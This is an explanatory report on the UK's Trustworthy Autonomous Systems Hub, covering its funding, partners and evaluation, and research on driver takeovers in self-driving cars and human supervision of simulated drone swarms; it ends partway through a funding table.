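# The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub's research on vehicles, drones, healthcare and industrial robots

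## What the hub was and how it funded work on particular uses

The UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub was a British research centre that studied how to design, regulate and operate autonomous systems that people can justifiably trust. An autonomous system is software or a machine that senses, decides and acts with limited human control, such as a self-driving car, a group of drones or a hospital robot. The University of Southampton led the hub, with the University of Nottingham and King's College London as partners. Its director was Sarvapali (Gopal) Ramchurn, a professor of artificial intelligence at Southampton. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research in Britain, funded the hub.

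The hub was at the centre of a wider programme, also named Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and worth about £33 million. The hub did its own research, gave grants to others and coordinated research groups that UKRI funded directly. A project that carries the programme's name may therefore have received no money from the hub.

### Structure, dates and budget

The programme began as a proposal to the "Big Ideas" scheme of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), one of UKRI's councils. EPSRC managed it with money from the Strategic Priorities Fund, which UKRI set up to support research across disciplines and on government priorities. The University of Southampton put the hub's share at £12 million in *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020). Middleton (2021), a Southampton computer scientist on the hub's defence and security committee,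 gave £11.7 million. Schneiders, a Nottingham researcher at the hub, later gave a higher figure of £14,069,722 in *Selected projects*, without a breakdown. This figure may include later additions or costs the universities covered themselves.

Work started in September 2020, according to *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, a page by Horizon, a digital research institute at Nottingham. Middleton described the programme's funding as lasting four years, which suggests it ended in the autumn of 2024. The hub was still active that summer. In the University of Sheffield's online announcement, *Launch of UKRI AI and Robotics Accelerator*, the hub invited researchers to apply by 14 June 2024 for help turning their work into products, and planned an investors' day for November.

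The nodes were separately funded research groups, each devoted to one theme. UKRI's original call, which Research Connect's *UKRI Funding Available for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Research Nodes* reproduced, offered up to £20.5 million for seven of them, at roughly £3 million each for about 42 months. UKRI launched six:

- functionality, at Bristol
- governance and regulation, at Edinburgh
- resilience, at York
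- trust, at Heriot-Watt
- verifiability, at Leicester
- security, at Lancaster

A node's theme could apply to many industries, so several nodes also worked on cars, drones or hospitals. Their grants had their own start and end dates. Lancaster University's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node Security* gives the security node's dates as November 2020 to October 2024.

In February 2021 EPSRC opened a third line of funding with the research councils for the arts and humanities and for the social sciences. It offered £3 million for up to four projects on responsibility, meaning how to design autonomous systems so that someone can trace, and answer for, their decisions and failures. Under UKRI's (2021) terms, the winners had to work with the hub and the nodes, but EPSRC ran the competition, by postal peer review and then interview. The programme's £33 million was made up of £12 million for the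 hub, about £3 million for each of the six nodes and £3 million for the responsibility projects.

| Kind of project | Who funded it | Who could apply or take part | Size and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile project | The hub | The hub's universities and partners | No published figure |
| Pump-priming project | The hub | Eligible UK research organisations | £50,000–£150,000; 12 months in the 2021 round |
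| Node | UKRI, through EPSRC | Separate research teams | About £3 million; about 42 months planned |
| Responsibility project | UKRI, through EPSRC and two other councils | Eligible UK research organisations | £400,000–£700,000; 30 months from January 2022 |

### Trust, trustworthiness and trust calibration

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is the set of properties, such as safety and reliability, that justify relying on it. A system can have one without the other, and UKRI asked for both. It said that people need to trust autonomous systems and that the systems "need to be demonstrably trustworthy". UKRI meant that a system should work consistently and as expected for its purpose, that its makers should take account of the legal, ethical and social setting, and that people should oversee it. The hub's motto for this was "trustworthy in principle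 and trusted in practice".

Trust calibration is the match between how far people rely on a system and how reliable it is. A driver trusts a self-steering car too much if they read email when they should be supervising it. A drone operator who keeps taking manual control of drones that are searching an area correctly trusts them too little, and slows the search. More trust would help the operator but endanger the driver, so whether a rise in trust is a good result depends on how well the system performs.

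An early hub project examined what trust consists of in practice. *Trust Me?* (McGarry, 2021) reports on an online workshop with 22 experts, 16 from universities, five from industry and one from the media. In small groups, they drew maps of the people and organisations that have to rely on one another when a system is in use. One participant described trust as "the other side of the coin of risk", meaning that the more harm a failure could do, the more it matters whether trust is justified. Another said that people have to believe both that a drone can do its job and that it will cause little damage if something goes wrong.

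The experts disagreed about what human oversight adds. Some wanted an operator who could correct the machine, for instance by sending a drone to a person its cameras had missed. Others pointed out that operators make mistakes too, and proposed that the system should question a doubtful instruction. One participant cited research in which people blamed the human supervisor more when an autonomous system erred, so it is important that supervisors know in advance what they are responsible for. The workshop collected opinions, mostly from academics, and did not measure behaviour. Participants thought that a cleaning robot and a healthcare robot need quite different levels of assurance, which is a reason to study trust one use at a time.

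### How the hub chose its projects

Middleton set out four routes into the hub's research programme, each open to a wider group than the one before. Agile projects were for the three hub universities and their partners. Integrator projects brought in the wider network, including the nodes. Pump-priming projects were open to research organisations across the UK and let researchers briefly test an idea before seeking larger funding. Anyone in the world could propose a "grand challenge", meaning a broad problem for research. The hub, nodes and partners would sift these proposals and then develop them through the other routes or through new UKRI calls.

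The hub held the kick-off meeting for its agile projects in February 2021, before the first pump-priming projects were due to start. Middleton gave no budget, length or selection procedure for the agile projects. Partners were eligible, so a project could be built around a company or public body from the outset, but he did not list an outside partner as a condition.

The pump-priming rounds are better documented. Middleton expected to spend up to £5 million on between 25 and 80 projects over four years, with two calls a year. The money could go to early-career researchers with an idea to prove, industry-led projects, basic research, staff exchanges or business incubation. Horizon's *TAS Hub Pump priming programme* (2021) announced a round of eight to ten grants in August 2021. At the stated grant sizes, the total would be between £400,000 and £1.5 million. Bidders could register from October,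 had to submit by 24 November and were to hear in February 2022. Successful projects had to begin that March and last twelve months.

That announcement required a mix of disciplines, particularly from the social sciences, arts and humanities, but did not require an industrial partner. EPSRC's written rules for the responsibility call were stricter. They did not require outside partners either, but every partner that applicants listed had to sign a letter explaining how its involvement would improve the research.

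The hub funded many projects on the scale of a year and £150,000, and by mid-2024 it counted more than 70 across AI and robotics. That is enough time and money to build a prototype, interview its likely users or run a laboratory experiment, but seldom enough to put a machine into regular service and study what happens.

### Partners and the 2024 showcase

The hub had over 60 partners at its launch. The University of Southampton named, among others, the defence companies BAE Systems, QinetiQ and Thales, the manufacturers Boeing, Siemens and Unilever, the technology companies IBM and Microsoft Research, the insurer AXA, the bank JP Morgan, the oil company Shell, the BBC and the government's culture, media and sport department. There were also charities, arts organisations and research bodies. Middleton counted 78 industry partners by early 2021, and according to the University of Sheffield's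 page, the hub had more than 170 partners in Britain and abroad by 2024. The later figure covers every kind of partner, so comparing the two does not show how much industrial support grew.

Partners gave the hub as a whole mainly advice, staff time and contacts. Hector Figueiredo of QinetiQ sat on the defence and security committee, for example, and partners helped to sift the grand challenges. In return, companies could advertise internships to the hub's doctoral students and ask its staff to match them with researchers. The think tank RUSI also held a three-day conference with the hub in the summer of 2021, *Trusting Machines?*, on lessons that healthcare and security could take from each other. Neither the launch announcement nor Middleton's slides mention cash, data or test sites from partners. The well-known names on the partner list show the hub's reach but give little indication of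 how much industry invested.

The programme exhibited its results at a showcase in London on 5 and 6 March 2024. The event's printed guide, UKRI TAS Hub's *TAS Showcase 2024* (2024), lists 26 booths and sessions on six sectors: transport, health and wellbeing, defence and security, energy and environment, culture and creative industries, and governance and regulation.

The transport speakers included the director of public policy at Wayve, a British self-driving company, and a member of the Law Commission of England and Wales. Bryn Balcombe of Oxa, which also develops self-driving software, gave a keynote on explaining what self-driving vehicles do. BAE Systems, Thales, the drone company Flyby Technology and the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory represented defence. Two hospital trusts took part in the health session, where a doctor from the York and Scarborough trust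 and university researchers presented the DAISY triage system. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the Military Aviation Authority discussed regulation.

Other parts of the event had less to do with heavy machinery. The UK Atomic Energy Authority represented the energy sector, whose exhibits included a route planner for electric cars and a system for detecting forest pests. BBC researchers and the artists' group Blast Theory represented culture. The first day opened with a musical robot for disabled performers.

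The sectors had changed since 2021, when Middleton listed financial services and industrial production among the hub's seven priorities. Neither had its own session in 2024, and no speaker came from a bank or insurer, although AXA and JP Morgan were among the founding partners.

The showcase also illustrates why funding is hard to trace. It exhibited research from the security node under the same banner as Kaspar, a robot for autistic children that had joined through a hub pump-priming project. Similarly, a company's place on a panel is evidence that it was interested in the subject, but not that it had adopted anything the researchers built.

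### Independent evaluation

The main outside assessment is *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF)* (2026), which UKRI commissioned from the consultancy Technopolis. It covers the whole £831 million fund, of which this programme was about four per cent, and reviews 34 programmes on subjects as varied as plant disease, modern slavery and quantum physics. The evaluators surveyed and interviewed over 280 people in 2025, analysed publications and read the individual programmes' own evaluations. They judged the fund good value for money overall, but found no empirical evidence yet of wider social effects beyond the use of research in policy and practice.

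The main report contains little that is specific to Trustworthy Autonomous Systems. It lists a budget of £33.9 million for the programme, which is not among the eight that the evaluators studied in depth. A technical annex describes the scope, funding and partners of all 34 programmes.

Technopolis's most concrete finding, based on interviews with government representatives, was that information from the hub helped inform the Transport AI Action Plan, which the Department for Transport published in 2025. Technopolis did not identify which research the department used or what it changed in the plan, so the example does not show whether any particular study influenced it.

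The evaluators also scored projects by how varied their members' earlier publications were, with 1 as the world average. *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, one of the separate responsibility projects, scored 3.3 and ranked among the most multidisciplinary in the fund. The score describes the mix of researchers in its five-person team and doesn't measure the quality of their findings.

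Policy documents cited the fund's research papers at 1.71 times the UK average, compared with 1.20 times for UKRI-funded papers generally. Because the figure is an average across the whole fund, it cannot show how often they cited any one programme's papers. Evidence on whether the hub's work improved driving, drone control or patient care has to come from the individual studies.

### Responsible AI UK

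UKRI funded an informal successor, Responsible AI UK (RAi UK), before the hub finished. RAi UK began on 1 May 2023 with £35 million, according to its first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024), and the two ran side by side for more than a year. Ramchurn became RAi UK's chief executive while still directing the hub. Joel Fischer, the hub's research director, took charge of research, and Kate Devlin, who had directed the hub's public engagement, became deputy chair of RAi UK's public engagement group. The head of operations also came from the hub. Researchers from the hub continued their work at RAi UK on subjects including the supervision of drone swarms and people's everyday dealings with robots.

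The new organisation continued to fund mixed teams through open calls, and launched 23 research projects in its first year. Its wider scope covers AI in general, including large language models (the systems behind chatbots) and the use of AI in policing and schools. Machines that move among people are now one of several strands. The second annual report, RAi UK (2025), features a transport project on robots in public places and plans for hospital and care organisations to pilot responsible AI in 2026. It also lists a white paper, written with the European association ETAIA, on lessons from Trustworthy Autonomous Systems and Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI. The lessons are about putting principles into practice and designing systems with the people who will use them.

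## Self-driving cars: public trust and the return of control to the driver

Some automated cars drive themselves only in certain conditions, such as on a motorway in fair weather, and need a person to resume driving when those conditions end. By then that person may have been reading or watching a film for some time. When the car issues a takeover request, they have to stop what they are doing, work out what is happening on the road and take control of a moving car.

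Returning control to the driver is difficult because people can grab a steering wheel faster than they can understand a traffic scene. Situation awareness means perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and anticipating what comes next. On a motorway, that might mean seeing brake lights, realising that there are roadworks ahead and expecting the lane to slow. Someone who has been looking at a phone has to rebuild the awareness that they would have updated continuously while driving.

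The Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reviews earlier experiments on how long drivers need to take back control and understand the road around them. Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers on real roads took back control in about three seconds on average. Lu and colleagues showed people videos of a three-lane road and found that they needed 7 to 20 seconds of viewing to recreate the positions of the cars, and 20 seconds or more to judge the cars' relative speeds. Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 40 seconds to regain stable control. The figures differ partly because the first measures a physical response, while the others measure understanding or the quality of driving. Together they suggest that a driver can take back control of a car well before they know what is around it.

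In an experiment by Marti and colleagues, drivers absorbed in reading aloud had more collisions after an unplanned takeover than undistracted drivers. However, Miller and colleagues found signs of drowsiness in 27% of people who only supervised an automated car, compared with 6% of those who watched videos or read.

### One takeover, step by step

The United Nations' rules for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its motorway lane and control its speed, give the person at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request. The Department for Transport tested takeovers in a simulator, where one scenario involved roadworks:

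1. The car drives itself at 68 mph in the left-hand lane while the person does a puzzle.
2. About 100 metres before a roadworks sign, the car beeps and displays "Take control of vehicle". It will pass the sign in three or four seconds.
3. The person puts down the book and pen, looks at the road and tries to work out the reason for the request.
4. They press a pedal or turn the wheel by more than five degrees, which switches the car to manual driving.
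5. About 20 seconds after the request, an overhead sign shows a 50 mph limit and the other traffic slows. The driver has to slow down too.

If the driver does not respond, a car that follows the UN rules stops itself safely. It also pauses films and games on its built-in screens when the request begins, but it cannot control a book or a handheld phone. The fourth step is a weak point because a driver can press a pedal without having seen the sign or put down the pen.

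### UCL's work on detecting awareness

A car could hand over control more safely if it could detect how aware the driver was. *Situational Awareness to Shift between Autonomy levels in Automated Vehicles* describes SA2VE, a doctoral project at University College London. The researchers planned to combine eye tracking with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. They would use these signals to estimate the driver's situation awareness and choose a suitable level of automation.

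They also wanted to improve the warning itself, using sound, light and touch. In an emergency, touch cues would guide the driver's response by indicating a direction. A robotic driving seat could deliver such cues by pressing on one side of the body, but UCL does not specify the device, the number of participants or any results. An EPSRC grant paid for equipment at the driving simulator, and the simulation company Ansible Motion offered the student a placement and software worth £6,000 a year. UCL does not name the hub as a funder of SA2VE, so hub funding remains unconfirmed.

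UCL cites Californian records in which 34% of collisions between 2014 and 2020 happened during a change between levels of automation. This is a large share for a usually short part of a journey, but the timing alone doesn't prove that the changes caused the collisions.

Some evidence suggests that EEG could help. In 2021, Kastle and colleagues, including the project's lead supervisor, Helge Wurdemann, found patterns of brain activity associated with situation awareness. They used existing recordings from a driving task and labelled awareness as good or poor by how quickly people reacted. Reaction time is only a rough measure of understanding, however. A separate experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues found that EEG reflected distraction but did not consistently predict how well people drove after a takeover.

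### The government's simulator study

The government commissioned a larger study of takeovers, which the Department for Transport published in January 2025. The research company Lacuna Agency ran it with UCL and Loughborough University. It used UCL's simulator in Dagenham, which the doctoral project had also planned to use, but that alone does not make it a continuation of SA2VE.

Lacuna recruited 97 people and analysed results from 87 of them, 63 at UCL and 24 at Loughborough. It left out the rest because of simulator sickness, missing data or failure to follow instructions. Each person completed eight trials, six with an activity and two without. The car drove itself for between two and four minutes before the takeover request, and the person then drove for 30 seconds. In the roadworks scenario they had to slow down. In the congestion scenario the car was travelling at 37 mph in heavy traffic,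 and they had to speed up when the traffic cleared.

The researchers told participants to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so" and did not mention the ten-second rule. They timed each takeover and used video to judge whether the person had fully stopped the activity and put it away.

| Activity before the request | Mean takeover time, UCL | Mean takeover time, Loughborough | Fully stopped, UCL | Fully stopped, Loughborough |
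|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, congestion | 3.08 s | 3.24 s | – | – |
| None, roadworks | 3.12 s | 3.58 s | – | – |
| Drinking water | 3.11 s | 3.87 s | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| Pretending to eat popcorn | 4.02 s | 4.59 s | 81.4% | 79.2% |
| Film on a mounted phone | 4.28 s | 4.57 s | 15.5% | 43.5% |
| Reading a magazine | 4.33 s | 4.50 s | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| Wordsearch or sudoku | 4.43 s | 4.67 s | 79.7% | 83.3% |
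| Game on a handheld phone | 4.58 s | 5.25 s | 12.1% | 82.6% |

The handheld game led to the slowest takeovers at both sites, which contradicts the study's executive summary, where phones are listed among the activities with quicker takeovers. The game added 1.5 to 2 seconds compared with no activity, and a car at 68 mph travels about 45 to 60 metres in that time. Most people took over within ten seconds, but times ranged from 0.7 seconds after drinking to 24.4 seconds after reading a magazine, so a rule based on the average driver would give some people too little time.

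Phones also caused a problem because many people started driving with the film or game still running. Some had tried to stop it and given up. The game's music kept playing after they put the phone on the passenger seat, and they glanced back at it or reached for it again as they drove. The low figures therefore reflect both phones that were awkward to switch off and drivers who chose to carry on. The gap between the sites for the handheld game, 12.1% against 82.6%, is also too large for the activity alone to explain.

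People took back control differently at the two sites. At UCL they used the pedals or wheel, while at Loughborough they had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to press a button. This extra step may have lengthened the Loughborough times, and may have given people a reason to finish what they were doing.

Evidence on the quality of driving is weaker. In congestion, drivers took significantly longer to reach 45 mph after either phone activity. At UCL, the delay was less than a second for the film and two and a half seconds for the game. In roadworks, drivers at UCL took between 14 and 19 seconds on average to slow to 60 mph, while those at Loughborough took less than five. UCL's drivers took 18.9 seconds even when they had been doing nothing, which points to a difference between the simulators or the measurements rather than an effect of the activities. Lacuna nevertheless presents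 the result as a sign that activities can impair drivers. No activity significantly affected how often drivers strayed from their lane.

Drivers also made little use of their mirrors. From the takeover request to the end of the 30-second drive, they looked at the road for more than 21 seconds on average but at the rear-view mirror for only a quarter of a second. Five drivers never looked at a mirror in any trial. The researchers regarded this as a gap in situation awareness, but no other car in the simulation changed lanes or overtook, so drivers needed their mirrors less than they would on a real motorway.

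Several features of the study may have made takeovers easier than they would be in practice. The researchers excluded people who needed glasses, although changing from reading glasses to driving glasses could take up much of the ten seconds. The automated drives were short and the same two scenarios recurred, so participants could learn what to expect. Some also kept watching the road because they did not realise they could ignore it.

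Lacuna recommended clearer instructions for drivers and a display that explains why the car is asking them to take control. Current requests typically tell drivers to take over without helping them rebuild their awareness, according to *Rebuilding drivers' situation awareness during take-over requests in level 3 automated cars*, a Nottingham simulator study of 49 drivers, 25 of whom received prompts to check for hazards before taking control. Training may also help. Shaw and colleagues taught drivers to check, assess and then take over. After a request, these drivers spent 1.8 seconds looking back at their non-driving activity, compared with 11.2 seconds for drivers who had only an operating manual.

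### Public trust and willingness to use self-driving cars

A self-driving car that returns control to the driver safely is of little use if people do not want it, and it may be dangerous if they trust it so much that they rely on it too heavily. Researchers have studied both problems, but in separate disciplines. Naiseh, Clark and colleagues (2024) mapped this literature in *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles* by analysing which papers other researchers cite together.

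The team first consulted 21 experts on the search terms, then searched the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for English-language work from 1980 to 2020 that combined "trust" or "risk" with "autonomous vehicle" or "automated vehicle". Two researchers screened the results independently, which left 936 papers. The team then analysed in detail the 15 most cited works on trust and the 15 most cited on risk, a total of 23 publications because seven were on both lists.

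The works on trust fell into three clusters:

- **Behaviour with automated vehicles:** experiments on when people monitor a system, rely on it or intervene. Körber and colleagues, for example, found that too much trust can make takeovers worse.
- **Uptake and acceptance:** mostly surveys of who would use or buy an automated car, in what conditions and at what price.
- **Models of people and automation:** general theories of how a system's reliability, a person's earlier knowledge and the design of the system affect trust and reliance.

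The works on risk formed two more clusters. One covers barriers such as cyberattacks, legal liability and the enormous test mileage needed to demonstrate safety. The other covers whether people's sense of risk matches what the vehicle can do.

Citation counts favour older work, and several of the 23 publications are about industrial control or office computers and predate modern self-driving cars. The review is therefore a better guide to the ideas behind the field than to its latest results. Naiseh and colleagues also found that most research treats risk as an individual judgement and neglects how public alarm can spread about a technology that is fairly safe. They knew of no study that had tested how drivers' intentions depend on different kinds of risk, such as financial, physical and social. Their model of how trust leads to use, built from the five clusters, still needs testing.

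Thomas Webster of Connected Places Catapult, a British innovation centre for transport and cities, was one of the paper's eight authors and helped review and edit the text. The paper lists no other role for the organisation. The paper credits an EPSRC grant, EP/V00784X/1, but doesn't name the hub.

A person's stated trust may not predict whether they use a self-driving car, for several reasons. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour that also depends on the price, the weather and the alternatives. Many studies measure trust with a questionnaire after the experiment, which does not capture how it rises and falls during a journey. People are often unsure what a given car can do, and may trust one level of automation but not another.

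An online experiment at Uppsala University, *Information vs situation* (2025), illustrates the difference between trusting a car and giving it control. Its 206 participants saw images of a motorway, where another car cut in, and of a suburban street, where their own car slowed for no visible reason before a school came into view. The amount of information the car displayed affected how much participants trusted it. How much control they would give it depended on the information too, but also on the road and on what had just happened. These choices were still hypothetical, because participants were responding to pictures and had nothing at stake.

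The British simulator study suggests a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. After their trials, 67% of UCL participants thought people should not be allowed to use a handheld phone in a self-driving car. Yet only 12.1% had fully stopped playing the phone game when they took over driving.

In *Trusting Autonomous Transport (Projects Episode)*, part of the hub's podcast series, Naiseh said that the public tends to hold an automated vehicle more liable than a human driver for a similar accident. He was leading a hub-funded project on how these views change as cars move from basic assistance to full automation. He expected people to trust the cars more if they knew who would be responsible for an accident.

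### "Mind the Gap" and the user in charge

The hub's 2024 showcase included two exhibits called "Mind the Gap", one on transport and one on healthcare. Both dealt with people who are accountable for an autonomous system but lack the knowledge or control to prevent a failure. For example, a driver who has just taken over is responsible for the car but may not yet understand its surroundings. A doctor who has to approve an AI system's recommendation without being able to check it is in a similar position. The hub's guide describes the aim of the work in a single line and gives no findings or funder.

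Wayve, Oxa and the Law Commission each sent a speaker to the showcase, but the guide does not list them as partners in "Mind the Gap". The Law Commission's speaker, Connor Champ, joined a panel with researchers from Oxford, Lancaster, York and Bristol.

In 2022, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission proposed a new legal role, the user in charge, for a person who sits in a self-driving car and could operate the controls but is not legally the driver while the car drives itself. They do not have to watch the road and are not responsible for steering or braking. They must be qualified and fit to drive, and must resume driving, with a driver's full responsibilities, when the car issues a takeover request. The role does not exist in cars that only assist the driver. *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review published by the government, also distinguishes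 features that aid drivers from self-driving systems that relieve them of liability.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 made the user in charge a legal role. Much of the Act needs detailed regulations before it can take effect, and in 2025 the government planned to implement it fully in the second half of 2027.

Regulators still have to decide what a user in charge may do while the car is driving. When the government consulted on lane keeping systems in 2021, some respondents would have allowed every use of a phone and others only hands-free calls. Many wanted users to keep their eyes on the road. The Law Commissions rejected this because it would remove much of the attraction of a self-driving car. The simulator results support treating handheld phones differently from built-in screens, which the car can switch off. But Lacuna did not test built-in screens, and warned that people might need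 extra time to shift their attention even after a film had stopped.

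## Drone swarms, ships and industrial robots

Much of the hub's drone research was about human-swarm interaction, in which one person or a few supervise many cooperating robots or drones. A supervisor may have to understand dozens of drones at once, whereas a person in a self-driving car has to understand one machine.

Drones in a swarm coordinate with one another, without individual pilots or a central computer directing them. Each drone reacts to its surroundings by following simple rules, such as keeping its distance from its neighbours while flying in roughly the same direction. The group's movement emerges from these reactions, so an operator cannot necessarily explain it by looking at a single drone.

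Suppose a drone swarm flies over an injured person and reports nothing. The nearest drone may have had a poor view, its reading may have conflicted with the other drones' readings, or its message may not have got through. An operator who checks that drone's camera can rule out only the first cause.

### What an operator has to decide

To work out what a swarm operator would do, the hub's researchers asked people who design and operate uncrewed vehicles. *Industry Led Use-Case Development for Human-Swarm Operations*, by Clark, Naiseh and colleagues, describes a three-hour online workshop with 11 professionals from defence and maritime organisations, recruited through the hub's partners. The professionals split into three groups, and each group invented a mission. One mission was to search for civilians and threats, another was to deliver medical supplies, and the third was to find and evacuate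 casualties. The researchers combined these into one scenario, in which a swarm of drones searches for people trapped by a hurricane in the debris of a settlement.

Before the search, the operator studies a map, decides where survivors are most likely to be, such as schools or housing blocks, and assigns drones to blocks of airspace. Once the drones are flying, the operator monitors their batteries, connections and condition, and decides whether to recall a drone, move the drones closer together to improve the signal or send one to take another picture. A second person, the analyst, checks the images, ranks the casualties by urgency and chooses where to send rescuers or ground vehicles. The two jobs can conflict, because a drone that goes back for a better picture is not searching new ground.

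If communications fail, the drones follow instructions the operator set in advance, such as patrolling the same area until the connection returns.

The workshop produced a plausible but hypothetical mission, which gave later studies a common scenario. The University of Southampton's *Trustworthy human swarm partnerships in extreme environments* describes the hub project that the workshop belonged to. The project's algorithms estimated the state of the swarm and recommended actions to the operator, and the researchers evaluated the system on a simulator.

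### What pilots and swarm experts want to know

For *Trustworthy UAV relationships*, Parnell, Fischer and colleagues interviewed six drone pilots, all men, with 6 to 400 hours of recorded flying. They adapted an interview method designed for airline pilots, which covers what a person knows from experience, what information they have and what they do. Each pilot described a real operation, such as a search or a flight to collect data in a remote place, and answered questions about trust.

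The researchers sorted the pilots' comments on trust into themes. For single drones, the most common theme was the pilot's past experience, with 23 mentions, followed by the drone's current status, with 17. Most of the pilots said they came to trust a drone by operating it and learning how it behaved. They were wary when it flew out of sight, because they could no longer compare the data on the screen with what they saw and heard.

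None of the six had operated a swarm, so their views on swarms were predictions. One said that if a drone failed, he would want to know what all the others were going to do. Another imagined half the swarm suddenly landing. This could be a correct response to an approaching aircraft, but an operator who did not know the procedure would think it was a serious fault. That operator might then take control of drones that were behaving safely, which is a failure of trust calibration.

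Parnell and colleagues recommended extensive training, live information on the swarm's condition, and official standards for drones and their operators. They noted that the drone pilots' answers varied widely, whereas airline pilots tend to give very similar answers in such interviews because their training is so uniform. How often the drone pilots mentioned a topic is a rough guide to its importance, because there were only six of them and several questions were directly about past experience.

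In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) looked at what a swarm should explain to its operator. They sent an online questionnaire to swarm specialists and analysed 26 responses, about three quarters of them from academics and doctoral students. The questionnaire described two problems in the hurricane scenario. In one, the swarm suddenly stops on its way to the search area, and in the other it fails to find all the casualties. The specialists suggested causes and wrote the questions they would ask to find the fault.

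| Subject | Explanations suggested | Questions asked | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between drones | 24 | 18 | How many drones detected the casualty? |
| Route | 22 | 14 | Why did the swarm take this route and not another? |
| Communication | 19 | 6 | How accurately do the drones exchange information? |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 | What are the limits of the sensors? |
| Division of tasks | 14 | 8 | Why are this many drones searching this area? |
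| Design of the swarm | 5 | 6 | How did the designers choose the number of drones? |

Agreement between drones, which does not arise as a subject with a single drone, came first on both counts. However, the order partly reflects the two problems, since people would ask about the route when a swarm has stopped and about what the drones detected when a casualty has been missed.

The specialists also saw risks in explanations. Reading one in an emergency could distract the operator and delay their response. A swarm of 100 drones could produce far more detail than anyone can use, so the system would have to summarise it. In an earlier experiment by Mualla and colleagues, people preferred filtered explanations to a full account from every robot, and understood the swarm better with them. Explanations can also be out of date by the time they reach the operator, and one specialist thought it might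 then be better not to show them. Naiseh and colleagues collected opinions and did not test whether any of these explanations would improve an operator's decisions.

### Experiments with simulated swarms

The hub's researchers ran their experiments on HARIS (Human And Robot Interactive Swarm), a simulator that people can use in a web browser. *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) shows how a person can help the swarm. By default, five drones fly towards 12 possible casualties, and each camera image becomes sharper as the drone approaches. A person who sees early that a target is not a casualty can dismiss it and save the drone the rest of the journey.

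How much the operator should see depends on the task. In an earlier study with 100 participants, Soorati and colleagues found that people preferred a heatmap of the whole swarm when the swarm was large or time was short, but wanted to see individual drones when looking for faults.

In *The Effect of Data Visualisation Quality and Task Density on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Abioye, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) tested whether sharper pictures would help people direct drones. They recruited 120 people online to direct drones over a simulated park and decide whether each picture showed a human casualty. Everyone received low-resolution pictures. One group could also request a better picture, but had to wait while a spare drone flew out to take it. Each participant had eight minutes for each of two missions, one with eight targets and one with 12.

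The group with this option requested a better picture for 47% of the targets they classified. They classified 87% of targets correctly, compared with 73% in the other group, and wrongly dismissed 49 real casualties, compared with 83. But they classified fewer targets, 656 against 720, and the share of all casualties found did not differ significantly between the groups.

Abioye and colleagues concluded that the two groups performed about equally well overall. Their combined score gave speed twice the weight of accuracy, which suits a search with plenty of rescuers to check false alarms. The researchers acknowledged that accuracy matters more when rescuers are scarce, and in that case the group with better pictures did better.

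That group also trusted the swarm more and reported a heavier workload. The drones flew the same way for both groups and the pictures came from a prepared database, so the rise in trust reflects what people could see. Increasing the number of targets from eight to 12 had no significant effect on trust, workload or how well people thought they had done, perhaps because the second mission was not much harder.

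Another experiment gave operators a forecast of when their mission would finish. In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues asked 60 people to deliver 40 simulated parcels within six minutes and a budget of £2,000, once with the forecast and once without. Participants could use four to ten drones, and adding drones sped up the deliveries but cost more. The forecast shown on screen was the time by which a mathematical model calculated that they had a 99% chance of finishing.

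With the forecast, people delivered an average of 39.55 parcels instead of 38.80, and took 314 seconds instead of 329. Both differences were statistically significant but small, partly because people nearly completed the task even without the forecast. Workload and the cost per parcel hardly changed. Abioye and colleagues did not examine how the forecast's accuracy affected people's trust or performance, so the experiment cannot show whether operators would notice a bad forecast or make a mistake by following it.

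An interface could also adapt to how hard the operator is working. Questionnaires are unsuitable for this because people fill them in afterwards. Abioye, Landowska and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Human-Swarm Interaction based on Workload Measurement using Functional Near-Infrared Spectroscopy*, proposed measuring workload during the mission with a device that shines light into the scalp to track changes in the brain's blood oxygen. They aimed to establish baseline measurements and develop an adaptive interface. Showing that it helps would still require comparing it with an ordinary interface.

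Workload may also depend on how the size of the swarm changes as drones fail or new ones arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated flocks. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate their workload from one to seven. Sixteen participants saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones, which changed by no more than two at a time. The other 18 saw flocks of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

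After a small increase in flock size, people generally rated their workload as equal to or lower than when the size had stayed the same. After a small decrease, they rated it as equal or higher, as if the effort of following the larger flock had carried over. These differences disappeared when the flock changed by eight drones or more. Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell when the flock grew by eight and rose when the flock shrank by eight.

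Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level. The ratings moved closer to it instead, but the researchers counted this as support for their prediction, reasoning that a large change makes the operator start afresh mentally. The ratings cannot confirm that explanation, and the researchers reported no tests of statistical significance. They suggested that designers could add drones gradually to ease operators in, and use large changes to clear leftover workload. The second suggestion is questionable because participants described large, sudden increases as stressful and disorienting.

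### Funding and evidence from real flights

The hub's grant number, EP/V00784X/1, makes its funding easier to trace. Clark and colleagues give the number with the hub's name, while Naiseh and colleagues give only the number. The review of public trust in self-driving cars by Naiseh, Clark and colleagues also cites the number, so the hub supported that work too.

| Research | Evidence | Funding acknowledged |
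|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues, rescue scenario | Workshop | Hub |
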